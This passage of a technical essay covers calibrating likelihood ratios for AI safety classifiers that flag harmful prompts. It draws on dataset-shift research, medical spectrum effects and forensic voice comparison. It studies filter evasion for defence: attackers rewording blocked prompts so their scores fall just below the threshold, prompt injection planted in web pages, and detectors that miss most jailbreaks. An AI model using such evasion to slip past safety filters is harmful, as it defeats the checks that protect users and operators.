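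However, pure base-rate shifts may be uncommon. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulate a disease that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, which a test measures with some error. When the whole population moves towards the cut-off, the disease becomes more common, but more healthy people also end up just below the cut-off, where the test often misclassifies them. The LRs changed about tenfold across the simulated range of prevalence. Harm is often a matter of degree too. If a service's traffic becomes more harmful because all its users have moved towards riskier subjects, the benign prompts will have changed along with the base rate.

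### When one class gets different scores

Suppose the benign prompts on a real service have a mean score of −1 instead of −3, perhaps because real users ask about more sensitive topics than the benchmark covers. The scores of harmful prompts and the standard deviation stay the same. The formula for equal-variance Gaussians then gives log LR = s − 1, where the old map was log LR = 1.5 s.

| Score s | LR from the old map | Correct LR on the service |
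|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 403 | 20 |
| 6 | 8,103 | 148 |

At s = 2 the old map still gives 20, when the correct value is about 2.7. The overstatement grows with the score, from a factor of 7 at s = 2 to a factor of 55 at s = 6. Correcting the base rate can't fix this, because the line has the wrong slope.

A service that flags every prompt with a score of s = 2 or higher would flag 6.7% of benign prompts instead of the expected 0.6%. Further testing on held-out benchmark prompts would not reveal the problem, because those prompts have the old mean.

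### A changed mix within a class

The classifier need not treat any individual prompt differently for this to happen. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary benign prompts, 20% of benign prompts on sensitive topics and 90% of harmful prompts. The overall FPR is an average of the two benign rates, weighted by how common each kind is:

- With 95% ordinary and 5% sensitive prompts, the FPR is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, and the LR of a flag is 90 / 1.95, or about 46.
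- With 70% ordinary and 30% sensitive prompts, the FPR is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%, and the LR of a flag is 90 / 6.7, or about 13.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a flagged prompt is harmful falls from 4.4% to 1.3%. On a service for nurses or security analysts, where nearly every benign prompt might be sensitive, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5.

The label scheme of *Opir* (2026), a family of safety classifiers, allows for benign material that touches on dangerous subjects, such as counterspeech, defensive cybersecurity and general medical information. The paper links a lack of such examples to over-refusal. Including them in a calibration set helps, but the likelihood ratio is right only if their proportion also matches deployment.

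A change in the mix of harmful prompts can affect the LR of no flag more than the LR of a flag. Say the 90% TPR comes from catching 95% of openly harmful prompts, which make up 90% of the harmful prompts, and 45% of disguised ones, which make up the other 10%. If the mix becomes 60% open and 40% disguised, the TPR falls to 75%. The LR of a flag drops only from 46 to 38, but the LR of no flag rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so passing the filter is much weaker evidence that a prompt is harmless. Detection rates do differ between kinds of harm. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested existing toxicity detectors on a dataset of real user prompts and found that ToxDectRoberta caught 22% of the toxic prompts overall but only 8% of the jailbreaks.

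Medical researchers have measured how much a changed mix can change an LR. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed a smear test for cervical cancer in 1,781 women. A positive result had an LR of 12.3 among women attending routine screening and 2.3 among women referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Of the women without disease, 6% tested positive in the first group and 40% in the second. The LRs differed partly because the people reading the smears knew the patient's history. When pathologists read the same smears blind, the LRs were 9.0 and 3.9, and the setting had no separate effect on the LR once Elie and Coste adjusted for age and the result of a test for the virus that causes the disease. That fits the explanation that the remaining gap came from the different mix of patients in each setting. Elie and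 Coste also note that sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 minus the FPR) can vary between groups without changing the LR, if the variations offset each other.

Calibration sets that contain only clear cases are especially risky because they can inflate the likelihood ratio (LR). Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, and so an LR of 32, when evaluated on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%, for an LR of 9. If 10% of patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection with the first LR and 50% with the second. A benchmark that contrasts blatant attacks with recipes and homework questions has the same design as the clinic study.

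One response is to calculate a separate LR for each topic. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formalises a case where this works, in which the odds of harm change within each topic but the harmful and benign inputs on that topic each look the same as before. The LR for each topic then still holds, even when the overall LR doesn't.

### Two stability assumptions

Someone with no labels from deployment has to assume that some property of the calibration data also holds in deployment. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes two properties that one could assume hold when estimating how common toxic comments are.

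The first is stable class-conditional densities, the pair of equations at the start of this section. Wu and Resnick connect it to cases where the label causes the text. For example, a customer likes or dislikes a product and then writes a review expressing that opinion. If more customers become unhappy, the number of bad reviews rises but their wording doesn't change. Lipton and colleagues use the example of diseases and symptoms. During a pneumonia epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than at other times, although pneumonia causes coughing as often as before.

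The second is a stable calibration curve, meaning that the same fraction of inputs with a given score is harmful in the calibration data and in deployment. This fits cases where the text produces the label. For example, readers look at a review's length, photographs and politeness, and then decide whether it is helpful. New kinds of reviews may arrive, but readers judge any given review as they did before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the full input, unchanged.

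The two assumptions conflict whenever the base rate changes. As Tasche's equations show, a stable curve fixes the product of the prior odds and the LR, so the LR moves in the opposite direction to the prior odds. Suppose half the prompts in a benchmark are harmful, but only 1 in 1,000 prompts on the service are. Under stable densities, a prompt with s = 2 has an LR of 20 on the service and a 2% chance of being harmful. Under a stable curve, the same calibration data give it an LR of about 20,000 and a 95% chance of being harmful.

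Wu and Resnick simulated four pairs of datasets, with 20,000 items each, to test how much error results from making the wrong assumption about what stays stable. They fitted a Platt curve to at most 2,000 labelled items from the first dataset, then estimated the share of positives in the second, once assuming stable class densities and once assuming a stable curve. In two of the pairs, the class densities were stable while the share of positives rose from 20% to 60%. In the other two, the curve was stable while high scores became more common.

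| What was truly stable | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Densities | weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption ruins the estimate when the classifier is weak, but puts it off by only a few percentage points when the classifier is strong. Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer accurate classifiers. It is less reassuring for safety classifiers, because an error of 3 points matters little when the true share is 60% but a great deal when it is 0.1%.

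### Why covariate shift does not guarantee a stable curve

Covariate shift can change the curve, whereas scores within each class stay stable if the inputs within each class do. Wu and Resnick explain that inputs with different chances of being harmful can receive the same score. The curve at that score is an average over all of them, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes.

Suppose two kinds of prompt both score 2, but one kind is harmful 5% of the time and the other 90% of the time. If the two are equally common in the calibration set, the curve gives a 47.5% probability of harm at s = 2. If the first kind makes up 90% of the prompts with that score in deployment, the correct probability is 13.5%, even though neither the classifier nor the relation between text and harm has changed.

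*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that the curve relating score to probability of harm stays the same under every covariate shift if and only if the score is "sufficient", meaning that it captures everything in the input that bears on the label. The result leaves aside inputs that never occur in the calibration population. A single number that summarises a long prompt is unlikely to be sufficient. Even a sufficient score loses this guarantee when an operator reduces it to a flag, because the chance that a flagged input is harmful depends on how far above the threshold the scores fall. By contrast, if the score densities within each class stay the same, so do the flag rates within each class, whatever the threshold.

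Covariate shift can also change the LR. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier's error rates can change under covariate shift, and that ordinary calibration does not guarantee they will stay the same. This happens in the example with 5% and 30% sensitive prompts, where each prompt keeps its label and score, but both the LR of a flag and the chance that a flagged prompt is harmful go down.

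### Which story fits harmful prompts

Treating the label as coming before the text is most justified when "harmful" refers to the author's aim. A person who plants instructions in a web page to hijack an AI agent has that aim before writing the text. If a campaign doubles the number of such people and they use the same methods, the base rate rises but the LR doesn't change. An ambiguous prompt is then more likely to be harmful than before, but a fixed calibration curve would still assign it the old probability.

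One argument for treating the text as the cause of the label is that annotators usually see only the prompt and judge it against a written policy. Wu and Resnick treat toxicity on social media this way, because the writer's words cause readers to find the message toxic. Most content policies for chatbots work similarly, since a request for instructions to build a weapon breaks the rules regardless of who sends it.

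Covariate shift and label shift can also occur together. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), if the input fully determines the label, the condition for covariate shift holds even when the label causes the input. A strict policy applied to the text alone nearly meets this requirement. But any change in the mix of prompts then counts as covariate shift, and the condition doesn't determine how the scores change.

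The causal direction therefore matters less than whether each class contains the same kinds of prompts, in the same proportions, in calibration and deployment. This match is plausible within one service over a few weeks, if attacks change in frequency but not in kind. It is much less plausible between a benchmark and a service, because the benchmark's creators selected its benign prompts and attacks, while a chatbot receives whatever its users send. Wu and Resnick, who also applied both assumptions to comments on three social platforms, acknowledge that they offer limited guidance on which one suits a real case.

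One suggested check is to apply two independent classifiers to the same unlabelled data and estimate the share of harmful inputs under each assumption. The assumption under which the classifiers agree is more credible. Tasche's 2017 paper explains why this works for the base-rate assumption. Under a pure base-rate shift, every usable classifier should give the same estimate, so a clear disagreement suggests that something else has changed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two guard models with similar training data may make the same mistakes.

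### Labels with a different definition of harm

An LR is evidence for a particular label. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, human annotators rated 10,196 of the 29,048 examples safe, 15,012 unsafe and 3,840 "Needs Caution". The developers count the "Needs Caution" examples as safe when they train their permissive model.

For example, suppose a classifier flags 1% of the safe examples, 50% of those that need caution and 90% of the unsafe ones. These rates are invented, but the number of examples in each group is real. If the middle group counts as benign, the FPR is 14% and the LR of a flag is about 6. If it counts as harmful, the FPR is 1%, the TPR is 82% and the LR is about 82. A company with a strict policy and one with a permissive policy would need very different LRs for the same flag on the same prompts.

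Datasets often disagree about such cases. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine safety datasets and had three language models relabel all 32,460 examples under a single scheme. The models agreed completely on 20,133 examples, and human annotators settled the other 12,327. The second figure overstates disagreement about what is safe, because complete agreement also required the same categories of harm. Some of the disagreements between datasets are about scope. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks the rules for agents but may not fit any category in an older content policy. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, notes that many organisations still use their own definitions, although a common set of hazard categories exists.

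*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* classifies this kind of change as concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. Monitoring the classifier's scores can't detect it because each prompt still gets the same score.

### Calibration examples chosen by the classifier

Labels are expensive, so companies tend to label the inputs that their classifier has flagged. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the same problem in prostate cancer testing, where men have a biopsy only if their blood test is above a threshold, so there is little information about cancer in the men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes the TPR look too high, because missed cases are not counted, and makes the FPR look too high as well.

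For a logistic regression, the effect is easy to work out. Let q1 be the share of harmful inputs that the company labels and q0 the share of benign inputs. If selection depends only on the score, both classes have the same chance of selection at any given score, and so the odds of harm at that score stay the same. The calibration curve survives. But the class odds in the labelled set are q1/q0 times those in the traffic, and subtracting them gives

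LR from the labelled set = correct LR × q0/q1

In the running example, suppose a company labels only prompts with s of 0 or more. Its sample includes 93% of the harmful prompts and 6.7% of the benign ones. Every LR is then too small by a factor of 14, so the prompt with s = 2 appears to have an LR of 1.4 instead of 20. Subtracting the class odds is correct in the previous section's case-control design because researchers there choose examples by their label.

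The remedy is to subtract the log odds of harm in the whole traffic. Wu and Resnick estimate these by labelling some inputs from every score range, applying the fitted curve to all the scores in the dataset and adding up the results. In their simulation with a strong classifier and 20% positives, the estimate was 20.4%. A company with labels only above the threshold would have to rely on the curve at scores where it has no data. Labelling low scores also requires a large sample. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 14,000 prompts with s below 0 is harmful in the running example, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The medical corrections for this bias are inadequate for the same reason when studies find few missed cases.

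Public datasets can have the same feature. To reduce labelling work, Lin and colleagues used Google's Perspective API to screen out 4,668 low-scoring prompts, which they treated as non-toxic without human labelling. They then evaluated detectors only on the human-labelled prompts, which include roughly half of the benign ones. If a detector flags none of the screened-out prompts, its FPR on the full dataset is about half the measured FPR, and the LR of a flag is about twice the measured LR.

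### Attackers who respond to the filter

Once in use, a filter also changes the inputs it receives, because people whose requests it blocks may try other wording. Tasche notes that both the content of spam and its share of all email vary over time, so a filter built on last week's email can work less well this week.

Suppose attackers' rewording lowers the mean score of harmful prompts from 3 to 1, while the mean for benign prompts stays at −3. The correct map becomes log LR = s + 1. The LR at s = 2 happens to stay at 20, so a check at that score alone would miss the change. But the LR at s = −2 rises from 0.05 to 0.37, which makes a low score much weaker evidence that a prompt is benign. A threshold at s = 2 also catches only 31% of harmful prompts, down from 69%. Real attackers wouldn't all lower their scores by the same amount. If some stopped rewording as soon as a prompt got through,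 their scores would cluster just below the threshold and raise the log LR there, which a straight line can't fit.

Harmful prompts collected before launch can't be used to measure how attacks change afterward. Neither can the harmful prompts that the filter caught, because those don't include the attacks that changed most.

### What each change does, and how to notice it

Unlabelled scores from deployment are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the running example with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, attackers' rewording changes the share of prompts above s = 2 only from 0.69% to 0.65%, because harmful prompts are such a small part of the traffic. The shift in the benign mean from −3 to −1 is far more visible because it raises that share to 6.7%. But an operator who assumed a pure base-rate shift would conclude that about 9% of the traffic had become harmful, when the true figure is still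 0.1%. Lipton and colleagues note that correcting for a shift is impossible without some assumption about what the two datasets have in common.

In the table, "posterior" means the chance of harm that the calibration curve gives for a score, with no adjustment for a new base rate.

| Change | Does the LR survive? | Does the posterior survive? | Data that would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
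| Base rate changes, both score distributions stay the same | Yes | No | Labels for a random sample of traffic |
| Base rate changes, calibration curve stays the same | No | Yes | Labels from deployment at several score levels |
| Different mix of benign inputs | Usually not | Usually not | Benign traffic sorted by topic, with an FPR for each topic |
| Different mix of harmful inputs | Usually not | Usually not | Recent harmful inputs sorted by type, including ones with low scores |
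| Different definition of harm | Usually not | Usually not | A sample relabelled under the deployment policy |
| Classifier selects the calibration examples by score | No, if the fit subtracts the class odds of the labelled set | Yes, within the range of labelled scores | Labels for random inputs from every score range |
| Attackers change their wording | Usually not | Usually not | New attempts against the current filter, and labels for inputs that it let through |

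## Simulations in which the true likelihood ratio is known

The true LR of a score depends on how scores are distributed among all harmful and all benign inputs. Nobody knows these distributions for a real classifier, so LRs from real data can only be evaluated against labels, which record whether each prompt is harmful or benign but not its true LR. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distributions and can calculate the true LR of any score, then measure how far the LR from a fitted map is from it.

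### Grading likelihood ratios against labels

The usual grade is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ [mean over harmful inputs of log2(1 + 1/LR) + mean over benign inputs of log2(1 + LR)]

A harmful input costs almost nothing if its LR is large, and a great deal if its LR is close to 0. For a benign input it is the other way round. An LR of 1 costs exactly 1 in either class, so a system that always answers LR = 1 has a Cllr of 1. Here are four invented prompts:

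| Prompt | Truth | Reported LR | Penalty | LR after PAV | Penalty after PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | harmful | 31 | 0.05 | infinite | 0 |
| F | benign | 7 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |
| G | harmful | 3 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| H | benign | 1/7 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The mean penalty is 0.23 for the harmful prompts and 1.60 for the benign ones, so Cllr is 0.91. Most of that comes from prompt F, which is benign but has an LR of 7.

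The last two columns split Cllr into two parts using the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, which finds the non-decreasing map that gives these four prompts the lowest Cllr. The Cllr after PAV, 0.50, is the discrimination loss. It remains because F ranks above G and no recalibration can swap them. The other 0.41 is the calibration loss. Prompts A to D in the first section were ranked perfectly, but their implied LRs of 19, 9, 5.7 and 4 give a Cllr of 1.32, all of it calibration loss. Using those LRs would be worse than ignoring the classifier.

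Cllr sums the loss from wrong decisions over all possible thresholds, and true LRs give the lowest value on average. Logistic regression minimises Cllr when both classes have equal weight, so it is hard for another method to achieve a lower value. In the running example, the correct LRs have a Cllr of 0.24. Forgetting to subtract the log of the class odds, which are 4, raises it to 0.31.

The split gives even well-calibrated systems a small calibration loss, because PAV fits the noise in the sample as well as the signal. Morrison, in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, simulated 100 scores from one class and 4,950 from the other, using distributions whose log LRs match the running example. On this sample, the true LRs had a Cllr of 0.251 and the PAV LRs had a Cllr of 0.231, so the split would give a calibration loss of 0.02 for LRs that contain no error.

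### Why expected calibration error depends on the base rate

Machine-learning papers more often report expected calibration error (ECE). Inputs are sorted into bins by their predicted probability of harm, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its actual share of harmful inputs, weighted by the number of inputs in the bin. Each bin can mix harmful and harmless inputs, so the result depends on how many of each the test contains. Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that this mixing can hide the most dangerous errors.

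Suppose a detector gives m attacks a probability close to 0. Bin b holds n_b of the N inputs, and m_b of those are missed attacks. They raise the share of harmful inputs in the bin by m_b/n_b, so they can widen its gap by at most that much. The bin has a weight of n_b/N in the average, and the most its missed attacks can add to ECE is therefore

(n_b / N) × (m_b / n_b) = m_b / N

Summing over the bins gives m/N. If m stays fixed while benign traffic grows, this contribution goes to zero.

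For example, suppose a detector gives half of all attacks a probability of 0.999. It gives the other half, and every benign input, a probability of 0.0001. On a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, its ECE is 0.25. On a million inputs that include the same 1,000 attacks, its ECE is 0.0004, which looks excellent even though the detector still gives 500 attacks a probability of 0.0001. Its Cllr is 3.3 in both tests if the probabilities are read at equal prior odds, because Cllr averages within each class before combining the two classes.

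Biswas also finds a large gap of this kind in a released detector, and proposes measuring calibration error on attacks alone, along with the detector's average confidence on the attacks it misses. Neither measure depends on the base rate. But a detector that gave every input a probability of 1 would have no calibration error on attacks, so these measures should be reported with a false-positive rate. Cllr doesn't need this addition because it is calculated from both classes.

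### Computed ratios against true ones

Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, used a simulation to compare computed LRs with true ones. The simulation has 1,000 sources, such as speakers or panes of glass, and a single measured property. The sources' means have a standard deviation of 2, and repeated measurements of one source have a standard deviation of about 1. The LR compares the explanation that a new measurement came from a particular suspect with the explanation that it came from someone else in the population. The simulation specifies both distributions, so the true LR can be calculated directly from them.

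Morrison drew 100 samples from this population, each with 100 sources and 30 measurements per source. Each sample yielded 3,000 same-source scores and 148,500 different-source scores, and Morrison fitted several maps to them. The table gives the typical error over 82 test comparisons, measured as the root-mean-square difference between the computed and true log LRs.

| Map from score to LR | Median error (base-10 log LR) | The same error as a factor |
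|---|---|---|
| PAV | 0.072 | 1.2 |
| Kernel density (a smoothed histogram for each class) | 0.088 | 1.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.124 | 1.3 |
| Gaussians with equal variances | 0.281 | 1.9 |
| Gaussians with separate variances | 0.552 | 3.6 |

Logistic regression assumes that the log LR is linear in the score, which was not true here because the different-source scores were extremely skewed. Its estimates still stayed within about a third of the true LR, and were usually too close to 1. The equal-variance Gaussian method, which van Leeuwen and Brümmer found as good as logistic regression on nearly Gaussian scores, had more than twice as much error on these skewed scores. When the Gaussian method used separate variances, its LR began to fall as the score rose past a certain point.

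Morrison still considers logistic regression the best choice overall. Kernel density estimation requires someone to choose the amount of smoothing, and its LRs dropped steeply just above the highest same-source scores. PAV may do worse on new data when it is fitted to fewer than 150,000 scores.

The specified distributions imply true LRs of only about 0.3 to 3.7, so an error of a third in that range gives little idea of the error at an LR of 100.

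The simulation also included scores that measured only the distance between the two items and left out how unusual the new measurement was in the population. Recalibration cannot fix this omission, and the LRs from these scores were off by a factor of about 1.6. In a harder version with four measured properties and several clusters of values, even the best score-based method had a median error of 3.72 on the log10 scale, a factor of about 5,000.

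LRs can be badly wrong in this sense and still be calibrated. A system that always outputs LR = 1 meets the condition that the LR of the LR is the LR. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) also uses this condition as the definition of calibration. For a safety classifier, the LR at s = 2 may be right on average for prompts with that score but far from the LR that the full text of any one of them would justify.

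### Small calibration sets

Simulations by Morrison and Poh show how sample size affects the fit of a two-parameter map. They generated Gaussian scores with equal variances and repeated the fit on 1,000 calibration sets, with either 10 or 100 scores per class. Their baseline was the equal-variance Gaussian method. Its assumptions hold exactly for these data, so all its errors came from the limited sample size. With 10 scores per class, the fitted lines spread widely around the true line, and the spread grew with distance from LR = 1.

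A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. When the true means are two standard deviations apart, as in one of their settings, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 40% with 10 examples per class and about 12% with 100. Because the slope multiplies the log LR, a 12% error in the slope raises the LR to the power 1.12 or 0.88. The table shows the LRs when the slope is one standard error too low or too high, ignoring any error in where the line crosses LR = 1.

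| True LR | With 10 examples per class | With 100 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 to 25 | 8 to 13 |
| 100 | 16 to 630 | 58 to 170 |
| 1,000 | 63 to 16,000 | 440 to 2,300 |

A hundred examples per class are enough to tell a likelihood ratio (LR) of 10 from an LR of 100, but they leave an LR of 1,000 uncertain by a factor of more than 2 in either direction. This is the best case, in which the log LR is linear in the score across its whole range.

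Morrison and Poh tested three ways to avoid overstating the evidence. The Bayesian method brought LRs closer to 1, but a substantial share of its score-to-LR maps still overstated the evidence. Logistic regression with pseudodata equivalent to five real examples almost always gave LRs more cautious than the true LR. The empirical lower and upper bounds were the most cautious and usually had the worst Cllr. With 100 scores per class, the unmodified Gaussian method performed best or nearly best.

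The same paper also compares the methods on a real case, in which the question was which of two sisters had spoken on a recording. The analysts had five recordings of each sister. The Gaussian method favoured the younger sister by more than 10^18 to 1, the Bayesian method by 2,439 to 1, the bounds by 5 to 1, and regularised logistic regression by 4.6 to 1. Nobody knows the true LR, but ten recordings can't support a figure of 10^18.

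In an artificial example, Brümmer and de Villiers distorted the true log LRs in several ways and compared the resulting decisions over a range of thresholds. Halving every log LR was the only distortion that never led to worse decisions than using LR = 1 for every case. At thresholds with fewer than 30 false alarms, one set of distorted LRs appeared to give better decisions than the true LRs, which shows how unreliable such a comparison is when errors are scarce.

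Wang and Hughes, in *System performance as a function of calibration methods, sample size*, simulated more realistic scores for 20 to 100 speakers, using means, spreads and skewness from a study of how people say "um". With 20 speakers, there were 20 same-speaker scores and 380 different-speaker scores; with 100 speakers, there were 100 and 9,900. They drew new calibration and test scores 100 times for each number of speakers. The range in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest Cllr in those 100 repetitions.

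| Method | Mean Cllr | Range of Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.37 to 0.38 at all sizes | 0.27 with 20 speakers, 0.06 with 100 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.54 with 20 speakers, 0.41 with 100 | about 0.1 or less |
| Bayesian method | 0.54 to 0.56 at all sizes | about 0.1 or less |
| Empirical bounds | 0.65 to 0.66 at all sizes | 0.59 with 20 speakers, about 0.27 with 100 |

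More data made logistic regression's performance more consistent but no better on average. Wang and Hughes recommend it for more than 40 speakers. With fewer, they prefer the regularised or Bayesian version, because they would accept worse average performance to make the results depend less on which speakers are in the sample.

The last two methods probably ranked low as much because of the shape of the scores as because of the sample size. The Bayesian method assumes equal variances, but the simulated standard deviations were 6.6 for same-speaker scores and 56.6 for different-speaker scores. Wang and Hughes ran Morrison and Poh's software, which applies the bounds on top of the equal-variance Gaussian method. Their test sets were also as small as their calibration sets, so part of each range comes from noise in measuring Cllr.

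Morrison and Poh acknowledge in hindsight that pseudodata worth five examples may shrink LRs more than one would like. They also point out that Cllr does not reward avoiding overstatement, which matters in court. There is less reason to favour LRs near 1 in a safety filter. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, shrinking an LR from 1,000 to 100 lowers the estimated chance of harm from 50% to 9%, which might lead an operator to let an attack through.

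### Straight lines and warped scores

Bi-Gaussianized calibration maps scores to log LRs with a smooth curve instead of a straight line. One version first fits an ordinary logistic regression and computes its Cllr on the calibration data. It then finds the only perfectly calibrated pair of equal-variance Gaussians with that Cllr. For a Cllr of 0.24, their standard deviation is 3. Finally, it ranks all the calibration scores together, regardless of class but with equal total weight for the two classes, and gives each score the log LR at the same rank in an equal mixture of the two Gaussians.

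Morrison tested this on two simulated datasets, each with 100 same-source and 4,950 different-source scores for calibration and the same numbers for testing. In the first dataset, the scores were Gaussian with equal variances, and in the second, the same-source scores were skewed and less spread out.

| Cllr on test scores | Equal-variance Gaussians | Skewed scores |
|---|---|---|
| True LRs | 0.212 | 0.138 |
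| Logistic regression | 0.213 | 0.134 |
| Bi-Gaussianized calibration | 0.213 to 0.216 | 0.140 |
| PAV | 0.220 | 0.137 |

On the skewed data, logistic regression and PAV appear to perform better than the true LRs, which can only be due to chance. Chance also explains why the true LRs had a Cllr of 0.251 on the calibration half of the first dataset and 0.212 on the test half. A test with 100 examples in the smaller class is therefore too noisy to rank methods that differ by 0.01 in Cllr.

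Morrison favors bi-Gaussianized calibration because its log LRs looked more like a perfectly calibrated Gaussian pair in every test, which is Morrison's criterion for choosing between methods with the same Cllr. But the method is designed to approximate that pair. Morrison acknowledges that the pair does not represent the distribution of the true LRs, and that another calibrated family could have served as the target. In the skewed simulation, logistic regression also came close to the true map over the middle range of scores. The case for switching from logistic regression is therefore fairly weak where a straight line fits reasonably well.

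The most informative test used 1,000 calibration sets and a single test set of 10,000 scores per class, large enough to remove most of the noise from the results. True LRs would have a Cllr of 0.241, and every fitted map had a higher one. The difference was small except for PAV and a few outliers, even with 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source calibration scores. Logistic regression had a slightly lower median Cllr than the new method but more extreme failures. Morrison concludes that 50 to 100 items may be enough, depending on how much overfitting one can tolerate.

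### How far the advice on sample size carries

Those 50 to 100 items are sources such as speakers, and comparing 100 speakers with one another yields 4,950 different-speaker pairs. Prompts aren't compared in pairs, so a team that wants 4,950 benign scores has to collect 4,950 benign prompts, which should also be independent of one another. Morrison and Poh treat scores that reuse the same recordings as dependent, and base the weight of their pseudodata on the number of speakers rather than the number of scores. A thousand jailbreaks generated from one template should probably be treated similarly, since they may contain little more information than a handful of distinct ones.

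The advice also concerns Cllr, which is not very sensitive to errors at high LRs. If one of 1,000 benign prompts gets an LR of 1,000, it adds only 0.005 to Cllr. A map can therefore have a low Cllr and still be unreliable at the high LRs that matter for a service where attacks are rare.

A method that does not extrapolate can still produce LRs that are too large. Bi-Gaussianized calibration gives any score above the highest calibration score the same LR as that highest score. With 100 harmful and 4,950 benign examples and the Gaussian pair from the simulation, this maximum is about 96,000, 19 times the number of benign examples. On real comparisons of glass fragments, with 51,040 different-source scores, the method produced an LR of 10^15. In an earlier analysis of the same glass data, the empirical bounds capped LRs at about 34,000.

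The simulations support using logistic regression for moderate LRs with about 100 independent examples of the rarer class and several thousand of the other. For an LR of 1,000 or more, the limiting factor is the number of benign examples, as the earlier calculation with Doddington's rule of 30 errors showed.

### Calibration and test scores from the same source

In all four studies, the calibration and test scores come from the same simulated population. The studies therefore measure the error from having too few examples or a map of the wrong shape, but not the error from calibrating on examples from a different population. Wu and Resnick did simulate a change between two datasets, but they graded the estimated share of positives, not the LRs. According to Morrison's 2015 paper, failure in simulation under favourable conditions is a reason to reject a method, but success does not guarantee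 that it will work on real data.

The running example shows how large the missing error can be. Suppose a developer has unlimited calibration data, so that log LR = 1.5 s is exact, and this map has a Cllr of 0.24 on held-out data. If the benign mean on the real service is −1, as in the previous section, the same map has a Cllr of 0.68 there. A map fitted to the service's own data would have a Cllr of 0.52, because the two classes overlap more there. The remaining 0.16 is calibration loss, which collecting more of the same calibration data would not reduce. It is far more than the loss typically caused by fitting the line to only 50 same-source scores in Morrison's simulation.

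## What forensic practice requires of calibration data

Forensic scientists who compare voices use logistic-regression calibration, and a wrong LR can mislead a court, so they have had to work out which recordings are suitable for calibration. According to Morrison, their rule is that the calibration data must represent the relevant population, meaning the people who might have been speaking if the suspect was not, and must also reflect the conditions of the recordings in the case. If the data don't meet both requirements, calibration itself makes the LRs wrong, however well the regression fits.

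### A telephone call and a police interview

Suppose a call centre has recorded a threatening call, and the police have recorded an interview with a suspect. *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common kind of case, in which the two recordings usually differ even when the same person speaks on both. The caller may be angry or out of breath. The telephone line distorts the voice, there may be traffic in the background, and the interview room may echo. Voices also vary over time, so a long gap between the recordings adds to the difference.

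When the recordings in a case differ like this, Morrison requires the same difference within every pair of calibration recordings. The analyst needs speakers from the relevant population, say men with the caller's accent, and must have both a noisy telephone call and an interview in an echoing room from each. The analyst then compares each call with the same speaker's interview to get same-speaker scores, and with the other speakers' interviews to get different-speaker scores.

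The running example can show what happens without this matching if we replace harmful prompts with same-speaker pairs and benign prompts with different-speaker pairs. For clean recordings, the correct map is still log LR = 1.5 s, with a Cllr of 0.24. Now suppose that noise and echo lower the mean same-speaker score from 3 to 0 and change nothing else.

| In the conditions of the case | Calibrated on clean pairs | Calibrated on matching pairs |
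|---|---|---|
| LR at s = −2 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| LR at s = 0 | 1 | 3.1 |
| LR at s = 2 | 20 | 14 |
| Cllr | 1.13 | 0.68 |

With the wrong calibration data, a useful system becomes worse than one that always outputs LR = 1. About one in six same-speaker pairs now scores below −2, and the map fitted to clean data converts each of these scores to a likelihood ratio of at least 20 to 1 in favor of different speakers.

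Morrison describes a real case with several faults of this kind. The speakers had West Yorkshire accents, and the questioned recordings came from a hidden microphone in a car, with engine and traffic noise. The calibration data were high-quality recordings of people with standard southern British accents. Each speaker was recorded only once, so the same-speaker pairs came from different parts of one recording. Such pairs probably score higher than pairs recorded on different days, so a map fitted to them would require too much similarity for a true match. The accents may have had the opposite effect, because two strangers from West Yorkshire share an accent that is missing from the calibration data, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

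If an analyst picks the test recordings by the same mistaken criteria as the calibration recordings, testing will not reveal the mistake. Morrison therefore treats the choice of data as a judgement that the analyst must make and defend before testing.

### The 2021 consensus on validation

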